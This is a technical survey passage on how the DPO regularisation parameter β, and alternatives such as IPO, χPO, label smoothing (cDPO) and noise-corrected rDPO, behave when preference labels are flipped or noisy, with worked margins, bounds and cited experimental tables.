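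*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates the two roles of β by dividing the loss by β. The slope becomes σ(−βh), which starts at one half for any β, and the target margin stays the same. The paper also treats β as the ratio λ/s, where λ is the weight on KL divergence and s is the scale of the annotators' noise. This ratio follows from the stochastic model of label error. If labels have temperature γ, a true reward gap of g produces log-odds of g/γ, and DPO's target margin is h = g/(γβ). The policy that best trades true reward against divergence at weight λ has h = g/λ. The two margins are equal when β = λ/γ, so for a fixed λ, doubling the noise temperature halves the appropriate β.

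Most researchers describe a larger β as a tighter constraint on the policy, but *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) describes it in the opposite way, as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. Either description can be right, depending on how long training lasts. In the same study, training runs that reached the same β by different routes produced measurably different models, so the final β doesn't fully determine the result.

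### A direct test on small models

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a stronger penalty protects against wrong labels. They first fine-tuned their policy, the 770-million-parameter T5-Large, to summarise Reddit posts or continue Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from this model and grouped them at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences, which they corrupted with fixed-rate, stochastic or Gaussian noise. They then trained the policy with DPO at β = 0.5 and measured its win rate, how often the reward model scored its answers above those of the starting model. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

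Win rates fell slowly and then steeply as label noise increased. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, but lost more often than it won at 50%. The factor 1 − 2ε may explain this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 45% removes half of it.

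At the same noise rate, the three types of noise did similar harm. This is surprising because stochastic and Gaussian errors fall mostly on close pairs. Win rate may be too coarse a measure to show the difference, since it counts a slightly better answer the same as a much better one.

Gao and colleagues then strengthened the KL penalty. This generally did not reduce the damage, and with fixed-rate and stochastic noise on the summaries it sometimes lowered the win rate further. They also raised the dropout rate, the share of the network's units randomly switched off at each training step, above its default of 10%, which lowered the win rate significantly.

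Removing data worked better under stochastic and Gaussian noise. The filter computed σ(g) for every pair, where g is the true reward gap, and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.39, discarded more than half of the data. It consistently improved win rates under these two noise types because the discarded pairs contained a disproportionate share of the errors. It did not help against fixed-rate noise, which is equally common at every gap, and a threshold of 0.99 left too little data in every case. These gains are probably optimistic for practical use, because the filter relied on the same reward model that defined the true rewards and scored the results.

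One explanation for the penalty's failure is that noisy labels already shrink the target margin, and a larger β shrinks it further. At β = 0.5, flipping 20% of the labels cuts the target margin for a 90% preference from 4.4 to 2.1, and doubling β would halve it again. The policy then improves less on the starting model and wins less often. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) observed part of this effect when they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, the policy diverged from the reference model more slowly over one epoch than with the original labels.

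This explanation assumes that the model learns the average preference on each kind of pair rather than memorising individual labels. Gao and colleagues also started from a β of 0.5, five times the common value, so they may have had little to gain by raising it.

### Sweeps of β in 2026

Later experiments do not establish a single best β. They use newer methods, but none controls the flip rate as Gao and colleagues did.

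*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports better results with a weak penalty. Its experiments used online DPO, in which the policy generates new answers during training and a reward model labels them. A separate "gold" rater judged the results. The policy's peak rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, a difference that corresponds to a win rate of about 99% on the usual Elo scale. Ratings did not rise with every reduction in β, but a strong penalty evidently held the policy back more than the labelling model's errors did.

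The opposite happened in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where a model created preference pairs by judging its own solutions. With β = 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration in the sweep had β = 5 and solved 13.56%, though supervised fine-tuning still did better. The researchers attribute the benefit of a high β to noisy judgements, since the model often failed to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

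The two results are compatible if the labels differ enough in quality. A high β prevents the policy from learning much of what informative labels contain, but nearly arbitrary labels contain little to learn, and the main danger is that the policy fits individual errors. Fitting a label to a given degree, z, requires a margin of h = z/β, so the policy has to move only a fiftieth as far at β = 5 as at β = 0.1 to fit the same wrong label equally well.

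In a third sweep, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train models on the preferences of individual annotators, who disagreed with one another. At β = 0.1 the models disagreed too often, at a rate of 93.9%. Raising β to 0.5 lowered the rate to 72.5% and raised the accuracy of the models' joint verdicts from 86.6% to 88.6%. Better data again did more than a stronger penalty, as adding preference pairs that represented the whole team reduced disagreement to 34.5%, with an accuracy of 89.3%.

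### Poor reference answers and flipped pairs

Wu and colleagues argue that β protects against a different kind of noise. They distinguish pointwise noise, meaning low-quality answers in the data that shaped the reference model, from pairwise noise, meaning flipped labels. Their analysis replaces the KL penalty with a limit: the policy should earn as much reward as it can while its divergence from the reference model stays below η. The best β for a given limit is then

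β* = √(V/(2η)),

where V is the variance of the reward across the reference model's answers. With V = 1, a limit of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1 and a limit of 50 to β = 0.1. If the reference model is poor, the policy has to travel further to find good answers, so the best β is smaller.

Their experiments support this. They added poor answers to the reference model's training data and left the preference data unchanged. On the film reviews, when all of that training data was low-quality, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. On HH-RLHF, the best β also fell as the share of poor answers rose.

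Flipped labels are harder to correct by adjusting β, because the analysis takes the reward as given and covers only how far the policy may move to increase it. With 40% of the film-review labels flipped, lowering β did not restore the performance the policy reached with the original labels. If the shrunken gaps were the only problem, a lower β should have recovered more of the lost performance.

Wu and colleagues therefore add a second parameter, β′, in a method they call Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO). Its loss is

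−β′ · log E[σ(z)^(1/β′)],

where the average runs over the training pairs. The gradient for each pair is the DPO gradient multiplied by a weight,

w = σ(z)^(1/β′) / E[σ(z)^(1/β′)].

When the policy ranks a pair against its label, σ(z) is small, and so is the pair's weight. For a correctly labelled pair with a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair with a loss of 1.0, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 with β′ = 1, and almost exactly 2 and 0 with β′ = 0.1. As β′ grows, both weights approach 1 and the method approaches DPO.

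With β′ = 1, Dr. DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(z)σ(−z), which is greatest at z = 0 and falls as z moves away from 0 in either direction. It therefore gives little weight to the pairs that most contradict the policy, which ordinary DPO weights most heavily. This works if the policy learns the correct pairs before the errors. At the start every pair has z = 0 and the same weight, and a flipped pair that the policy has already memorised gets a high weight. The method also reduces the weight of correctly labelled but unusual pairs, such as those where the better answer is a refusal.

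The main test used the HH-RLHF dataset and the Pythia-2.8B model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each policy's ranking matched the labels.

| Training labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points with 40% flipped, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the added noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead at 0% to errors already in the dataset. This is plausible given the estimates for HH-RLHF, but a loss that is better regardless of noise would also produce this lead.

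Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% with the original labels to 49.0% with 40% flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Extra errors should not improve a policy, so some of that rise is probably due to chance. At 40% flips, the two policies had similar divergences from the reference model (8.3 for DPO and 8.0 for Dr. DPO), so a larger divergence does not explain Dr. DPO's higher win rate. The best β′ fell as the flip rate rose, but they recommend 1 as a default.

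### Reinforcement learning with an imperfect reward

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive bounds in which the penalty and the reward model's errors enter separately. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, and a few extreme log-ratios can dominate the estimate, so they often clip each log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ. Tang and colleagues compare the objective that uses a learned reward and this clipped estimate with the objective that uses the true reward and the exact penalty, and they split the difference into three parts.

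The first part is sampling error. With n prompts, K answers to each, and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

(1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 prompts, four answers each and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 without a penalty and 0.21 with β = 0.1 and τ = 10. A stronger penalty makes this part larger because the penalty is itself a noisy estimate. The second part is the error from clipping, which does not disappear with more data.

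Wrong labels enter through the third part, the reward error. The KL term is the same in both objectives and cancels, which leaves a bound of

C · √L.

Here L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it trained on. C = √(1 + χ²) measures how far the policy's answers have moved from that data, where χ² is a divergence that grows quickly when the policy favours answers that were rare there. The penalty doesn't affect L, so it can only help by keeping the policy close to the reference model, which keeps C small.

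The bound is too loose to help choose β. By a standard inequality, C is at least e^(KL/2), even if the prompts stay the same. At a KL divergence of 10, C is therefore at least 148. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, the bound is at least about 15, but the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use the same separation to argue against relying on the penalty at all. They call it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a wrong reward by limiting how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximises that reward within the limit. They would rather correct the reward. They also point to Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, two successful training recipes without a KL penalty. Both train models to reason, and Open-Reasoner-Zero uses rule-based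 rewards, so their success is weaker evidence about rewards learned from human preferences.

Their own method adds a bonus to answers that have a high learned reward but a low probability under the policy, which keeps the policy from concentrating on a single answer. The bonus grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, because they assume the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. They tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a reward model that agreed with a separate evaluator on 85.7% of pairs. The evaluator's score rose by at most 1.43 with their method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. None of the runs had a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-chosen β would have done as well. The evaluator was trained on HH-RLHF and may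 share some of the reward model's errors.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) analyses GRPO when a program checks answers against a key that contains errors. It derives a critical share of errors above which training collapses onto the wrong answer. Adding a KL penalty shifts this threshold. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, so it should help on problems where that model favours the right answer and hurt where it favours the wrong one.

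Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured such an effect in a setting small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and the wrong answer held on average 13% of the probability the model gave to the two accepted answers.

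At the optimum of the penalised objective, the wrong answer's 13% share of accepted answers cannot change, because both accepted answers to a problem have the same reward and the formula for π* multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced the wrong share to about 2% and raised accuracy to 97.8%. Each of these wrong answers was rejected on the other 63 problems, so training made it less likely there. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, the answer also became less likely on the problem where it was accepted.

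A KL penalty with β = 0.3 removed this benefit. The share of accepted answers that were wrong returned to its original 13%, and accuracy fell to 82.1%. A policy that gave only accepted answers, in their original proportions, would have been right about 87% of the time. The five-point gap probably comes from rejected answers that the policy still gave. At β = 0.3, training raises the odds of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one by a factor of only e^(1/0.3), or about 28, which is too little to make rejected answers rare on problems that the model almost always got wrong at first.

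The result reverses when the checker accepts the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. Training on the other problems then no longer makes that answer less likely, and the shared weights spread it. In unpenalised runs with a learning rate of 0.003, the wrong answer's share rose by 60 percentage points, to about 73%, whereas the penalised optimum would have kept it at 13%. The model is tiny and the errors come from a checker, so the size of these effects may not carry over to preference training. Still, the results suggest that a KL penalty is more useful against an error that recurs across prompts than against scattered errors, which the rest of the data can correct.

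## Penalties that stay active on finite data

In DPO, the target margin is h = logit(p)/β, where p is the share of a pair's labels that favour one answer. This target is finite only if the labels disagree. When every label favours the same answer, p is 1 and the target is infinite for any β. This is the normal case, because most preference pairs have only one label. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed this problem and proposed a loss with a finite target. Later researchers found a related weakness in the KL penalty, which does too little to restrain a policy that favours answers the data hardly cover.

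### How one label can overpower the penalty

If a dataset contains a pair only once, widening the margin h always lowers the pair's DPO loss. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 at h = 10, 0.007 at h = 50 and 0.00005 at h = 100. With β = 1, it takes the same values at h = 1, 5 and 10. A stronger penalty (a larger β) therefore makes the loss fall at smaller margins but doesn't give it a minimum. The loss approaches zero only as the policy's probability of giving the losing answer approaches zero.

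Even without flipped labels, a preference can look unanimous when a pair has few labels. Azar and colleagues describe a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% for this reason. Three independent labels would all favour the better answer 51% of the time. A single label always looks unanimous, and 20% of the time it favours the worse answer. The DPO optimum then gives the better answer a probability of zero. Random flips at ε = 20% raise the chance that a single label favours the worse answer from 20% to 32%.

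Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three answers, comparing each pair once. Answer a beat b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every β they tried. If an answer appears once and loses, DPO drives its probability towards zero. A language model can write far more answers than any dataset contains, so many answers in the data appear only once, and one wrong label is enough to remove a good answer.

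This argument assumes that the policy can fit each pair separately and that training continues indefinitely. In a real language model, similar pairs share weights, and stopping early keeps the margins finite. Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF with a separate reward model may be less affected. Unanimous labels still imply an infinite reward gap, but reward models usually underfit, partly because developers regularise them, so the KL penalty is weighed against a finite reward. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

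### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues place these methods in one family. Each method trains the policy to maximise the average of Ψ(p) minus β times the KL divergence, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to a sampled alternative and Ψ is an increasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(p) = logit(p). Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% then increases Ψ as much as raising one from 50% to 91%.

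Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so the first improvement now counts for 0.009 and the second for 0.41. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as ordinary RLHF with an answer's average win rate against the reference model's answers as the reward. This reward can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty as DPO's unbounded reward can. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also draws this contrast.

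The IPO loss for one labelled pair is

(z − ½)², where z = βh.

The IPO loss reaches its minimum when the margin h equals 1/(2β), which is 5 for β = 0.1 and 0.5 for β = 1. Above that value, the gradient reverses and reduces the margin. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, training on one label raises the preferred answer's probability to 99.3% with β = 0.1 but only to 62% with β = 1. In the three-answer experiment, IPO kept the policy close to the reference model when β was large.

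With many labels on the same pair, the target depends on how they divide. If a share q favours y₁, and z is the scaled margin for y₁, the expected loss is

q(z − ½)² + (1 − q)(z + ½)²,

because a label for the other answer reverses the sign of the margin. The derivative is 2(z − q + ½), so the minimum is at z = q − ½. Random flips change q to (1 − 2ε)q + ε, which gives a new optimum of

z = (1 − 2ε)(q − ½).

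Every margin therefore shrinks by the same factor. The table compares the target margins of DPO and IPO for β = 0.1.

| True win probability | DPO, no flips | DPO, 20% flips | IPO, no flips | IPO, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 22.0 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Label noise shrinks every IPO margin to 60% of its original target, so multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, which lowers it from 0.1 to 0.06 here, restores all the original targets. Under DPO, larger margins shrink by a greater proportion than smaller ones, so no single β can restore them all.

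The correction also works with more than two answers. IPO's optimal policy follows the formula for π*, with each answer's average win rate w as the reward. Flips change w to (1 − 2ε)w + ε. The added ε is the same for every answer and cancels, so training on flipped labels with the smaller β gives exactly the policy that clean labels would give.

### Why IPO can still do badly

The correction holds for averages over many labels. When each pair has one label and the model can fit it, IPO moves the pair to its full target margin in the labelled direction, even if the label is wrong. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, one wrong label leaves the better answer with 0.7% of the pair's probability, which is little protection. Lowering β to 0.06 to correct the average for 20% flipped labels makes each memorised error worse, because it raises the target margin to 8.3 and cuts the better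 answer's share to 0.02%.

β also has to change with the flip rate, ε. Suppose an experimenter chooses β = 0.1 on clean labels and keeps it while raising ε to 40%. IPO's target for a 90% preference falls from 4 to 0.8, so a policy that started at 50% gives the better answer 69% of the time instead of 98%. DPO's target at the same β and flip rate is 3.2, which corresponds to 96%. IPO can score poorly at 40% noise because its penalty has become too strong for the remaining signal. Accuracy curves like those of Im and Li don't show this problem because they don't measure the size of the margin.

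*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) identifies another problem with a fixed β. On individual labels, IPO's target is z = ½ regardless of the size of the true reward gap. This is too high for close pairs, where the reward gap is below ½, and too low for clear ones. With enough labels per pair, the target would converge to q − ½, but with only one label, the loss cannot distinguish a close pair from a clear one.

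Azar and colleagues assume that both answers in a pair come independently from one distribution, which must cover every answer the reference model can give. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the IPO optimum depends on this distribution as well as on the preferences and the reference model. An answer paired with weak alternatives has a higher average win rate, so IPO makes it more likely.

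Some answers may never appear in the data. Azar and colleagues give a case with three possible answers in which the dataset compares only the first two. The loss then fixes only the ratio between those two probabilities, so the third answer can have any probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) finds the same problem in DPO. Its built-in penalty depends only on the margin within labelled pairs, so both answers in a pair can lose probability to unlabelled answers while the margin stays the same.

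Finally, a single β can undo the shrinkage only if labels flip at the same rate for every pair. Under the stochastic model, close pairs lose a larger fraction of their margin than clear ones. Systematic noise can even reverse some margins.

### A stronger penalty on rarely sampled answers

IPO bounds the reward and keeps the KL penalty, whereas *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) changes the penalty. The paper considers preference data whose answers come from the reference model. A reward learned from such data is accurate for common answers but little better than a guess for rare ones, so the penalty should be larger the rarer the policy's most likely answers were under the reference model.

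The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is half the average of (u − 1)² over the reference model's answers, where u is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The coverage coefficient K, the average of u over the policy's own answers, equals 1 + 2χ². Much as in the bound by Tang and colleagues, the average error of the learned reward gaps on the policy's answers is at most about √(K · s²), where s² is the mean squared error of those gaps on the reference model's answers.

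KL divergence grows too slowly to do this job. Suppose a policy raises one rare answer to 50% and shrinks all the others in proportion:

| Reference probability of the answer | KL divergence | K |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| 0.0001% | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Each time the answer becomes a hundred times rarer, the data contain about a hundredth as many examples of it, and the variance of its estimated reward rises about a hundredfold. K also rises a hundredfold, but the KL divergence increases by only 2.3.

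χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) adds the χ² divergence to the KL penalty, with the same strength β. In the loss, this replaces DPO's log u with

φ(u) = u + log u,

so the loss for one pair becomes −log σ(β[φ(u_w) − φ(u_l)]). The method also clips the quantity inside σ to the range from −2R to 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The logarithm has to stay because a pure χ² penalty can push a probability to exactly zero, where the algebra behind DPO breaks down.

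When u is small, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO, but the linear term dominates when u is large. Raising an answer from 10 to 20 times its reference probability adds 0.7 to the margin in DPO and 10.7 in χPO, so χPO needs a much smaller increase to fit the same label. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000 under the KL penalty and up to about 11 under the mixed penalty.

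### The trade between bias and overoptimisation

Huang and colleagues compare the trained policy with any other policy π*, whose coverage coefficient is K*. Up to constant factors, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of that of π* by at most

√(K* · s²) + βK* + s²/β.

The middle term is the bias from a strong penalty, which keeps the policy from following even a correct reward. The last term is overoptimisation, which grows when the penalty is too weak for the error in the reward. The best β is s/√K*. Since s² is proportional to 1/n for n training pairs, quadrupling the data halves the best β. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest K of any policy the model could represent, even when π* is well covered.

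The bound is more useful for comparing methods than for setting β, because its constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards and K* depends on a policy that nobody knows in advance.

A small example shows the difference between the penalties. The reference model gives an ordinary answer half the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of training pairs, and a filler answer has the remaining probability. The true rewards are ½ for the ordinary answer, 1 for the first rare answer and 0 for the other two. The model can represent only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare answers. With 1,000 training pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one.

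The next table shows what happens if it does. The shortfall is the reward the policy loses compared with always giving the ordinary answer.

| β | DPO: chance of the bad rare answer | DPO: shortfall | χPO: chance of the bad rare answer | χPO: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |

χPO does worse at β = 0.2 because its two penalties together hold the policy too close to the reference model. With the best β for each method, the shortfall is about 0.03 for DPO and 0.003 for χPO. Huang and colleagues extend the example with a second prompt, on which a strong penalty is costly, and prove that no β rescues DPO. Its shortfall falls no faster than 1/log n, while that of χPO falls as 1/√n. Going from a thousand pairs to a million halves the first quantity and divides the second by 32.

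At β = 0.05, DPO also lowers the probability of the ordinary answer from 50% to 4%, although the data contain many examples of it. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and this example shows one way that can happen.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A common remedy for these falling probabilities is to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which rewards the policy for reproducing given answers. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the combined loss as

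DPO loss − λ log π(y_w|x).

It tested weights λ from 0.01 to 0.5. The largest made the two parts about equal at the start of training, and 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares chatbot answers.

This term raises the probability of the labelled winner whether or not the label is correct. At a flip rate of 20%, a fifth of the answers it trains the policy to reproduce are the worse answers in their pairs. It also has no finite target, because −log π(y_w|x) keeps falling until the labelled winner has probability 1.

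The version that Huang and colleagues analyse applies the supervised term to answers from the reference model, regardless of labels. Label flips don't affect that term directly, but it still fails on the extended example. The two candidate policies differ only in which rare answer they favour, so the supervised term scores them equally and can't break the tie. Earlier proofs that DPO with a supervised term avoids overoptimisation assume a convex set of reward functions, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set also belongs to it. Here the average would score both rare answers at ½ and remove the reason to gamble on either. Neural networks generally don't form a convex set, though the example is a deliberately bad case, with only two functions and the tie broken the wrong way.

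### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. They added no label noise. They averaged the win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
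| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

In the first row, a standard setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within measurement error. χPO tolerates long training and a small β, where DPO collapses. Part of this advantage comes from the second penalty, which regularises χPO more strongly than DPO at any given β.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) confirms that KL regularisation is worse than χ² in the worst case, but finds little difference between the two divergences when the policy can't move far from the reference model. The theory also assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. In UltraFeedback, many models wrote them, including GPT-4, so the guarantees for χPO and for DPO with a supervised term don't apply. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026)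 tested both methods on this dataset. Both were consistently beaten by the paper's own method, PEPO, which doesn't require information about where the answers came from.

### Flipped and private labels

The guarantee for χPO covers sampling error, the error from having too few labels. It assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that the squared error s² shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Flipped labels break this assumption. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the estimated reward gap for a pair with a 90% preference is too small, with a squared error of about 1.3 however large the dataset is. A χ² penalty can limit the effect of these errors on rare answers, but it doesn't remove them.

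χPO gives even less protection against a wrong label when both answers are common. If each has a reference probability of 50%, the winner's ratio u can't exceed 2, so the linear term in φ has little effect. The rest of the margin has to come from lowering the probability of the loser, which is actually the better answer. With β = 0.1 and R = 1, the χPO loss on a single wrong label keeps falling until clipping stops it, when the better answer's probability is about 1 in 66 million, compared with 0.7% under IPO.

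*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts χPO to wrong labels by replacing its logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This loss can't exceed 1. Its slope falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.03 at z = −4, where the policy strongly contradicts the label. DPO's slope rises from 0.50 to 0.98 over the same range. IPO also uses a squared error, but in the margin, so its loss and slope have no upper limit.

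Part of their motivation is privacy. To protect annotators, a system can flip each label with a known probability ε before storing it, a technique called randomised response. The stored label, written as +1 or −1, then understates the true average by the factor 1 − 2ε, so Zhou and colleagues divide it by that factor. They also allow a share α of labels to come from an arbitrary, unknown source. Their bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to

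(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(log(N/δ)/n) + √α,

where N is the number of policies the model can represent and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Known flips cost data, but enough pairs make the first term as small as one likes. Unknown corruption leaves a permanent error, with √α equal to 0.1 when α is 1% and 0.32 when it is 10%. If the corruption happens after the deliberate flips instead of before them, the last term grows to √(α/(1 − 2ε)). The first term also improves on the robust version of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues, whose guarantee for linear models shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so that halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

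Label privacy alone doesn't require the squared loss. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) keeps a logarithmic loss in its private version of χPO and still proves a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a similar coverage condition for training with only a KL penalty. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies how the order of privacy protection and corruption affects RLHF and DPO.

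Zhou and colleagues tested their squared loss on GPT2-large with 1,697 pairs of GPT-4o-written answers to questions about money. They deliberately flipped labels at a rate of 38% and corrupted another 10%. When they corrupted labels before flipping them, about 40% of the final labels were wrong, and the win rate over the starting model was 67.0% with the squared loss and 64.2% with the original χPO loss. When they corrupted labels after flipping, about 44% were wrong, and the win rates were 60.0% and 59.8%. The test set had only about 170 prompts, so that 0.2-point difference is less than one prompt per run. The experiment did not include DPO or IPO.

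## Label smoothing and noise-corrected losses

Zhou and colleagues rescale each stored label because they know how often their system flipped labels. The DPO loss can also use a flip rate, in two ways with opposite effects. Label smoothing trains each pair towards a less certain target, which stops the margin from growing. Noise correction strengthens the learning signal to make up for the part that wrong labels cancel.

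### Smoothing the target

Write L(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss on a label as given, so that L(−z) is the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. The smoothed loss is a weighted average of the two:

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z).

Eric Mitchell called this method conservative DPO, or cDPO, in a note from 2023. Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, the smoothed loss equals L(z) + εz, which is the DPO loss plus a charge on the margin. Its slope is ε − σ(−z), which is zero when σ(−z) = ε, or

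z = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.1 the stopping point is z = 2.20, where the model gives the labelled winner a 90% chance. Above that value the gradient reverses and shrinks the margin.

Smoothing therefore gives a pair with a single label a finite target, as IPO does. IPO's target of z = ½ corresponds to a smoothing rate of 38%. A rate of 10% allows much larger margins, and with β = 0.1 the policy stops at h = 22. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, fitting one wrong label at that rate leaves the better answer with about one part in 3.5 billion of their combined probability. With 40% smoothing, the better answer keeps 1.7%.

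When there are many labels, smoothing adds to the shrinkage that flips cause instead of undoing it. If a share q of the labels favours an answer, the smoothed loss is lowest at σ(z) = (1 − 2ε)q + ε. Flips at rate ε change a preference by the same formula. With ε = 20%, flips turn a 90% preference into 74%, and smoothing at the same rate turns that into 64%.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO from another loss, the negative logarithm of the chance that the model assigns to a noisy label,

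−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

The smoothed loss is an upper bound on the noisy-label loss. Both have been rejected because neither equals the clean DPO loss on average. With many labels, however, the noisy-label loss is lowest where (1 − 2ε)σ(z) + ε matches the observed win probability, and at that point σ(z) equals the true win probability.

### A loss that is right on average

Their own loss, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

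[(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose that z is the policy's margin in favour of the better answer. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z). With probability ε the label is wrong, z changes sign, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(−z) − εL(z). In the average of the two, the terms in L(−z) cancel and the terms in L(z) add up to

[(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(z) = (1 − 2ε)L(z).

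Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(z), the loss under the clean label. For example, with ε = 20% and z = 1, the corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a wrong one. The average of these, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.31, which equals L(1).

The same correction works for other losses, including those of IPO, SLiC and reward models, because the proof uses nothing specific to DPO.

Later papers sometimes get the sign wrong. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints rDPO with a plus sign and without the division, which makes it cDPO. It reports length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores of 47.8% for rDPO and 46.8% for DPO with a Llama-3-8B model, but it is unclear which loss produced the rDPO score. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) makes the opposite error and prints cDPO with a minus sign.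 It proves that a pair with a flipped label keeps contributing to the gradient however strongly the policy disagrees with the label. The pair's weight in the gradient approaches the same limit with either sign, so the result also holds for real label smoothing.

### Opposite changes to the gradient

The corrected loss simplifies to L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), where z is the margin in the labelled direction. The added term rewards a larger margin, which smoothing penalises. In DPO, a pair's gradient has weight σ(−z). Smoothing subtracts ε from this weight, and correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at 0.2 and 2 at 0.4. The table shows the weights at ε = 0.4.

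| z | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 2.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
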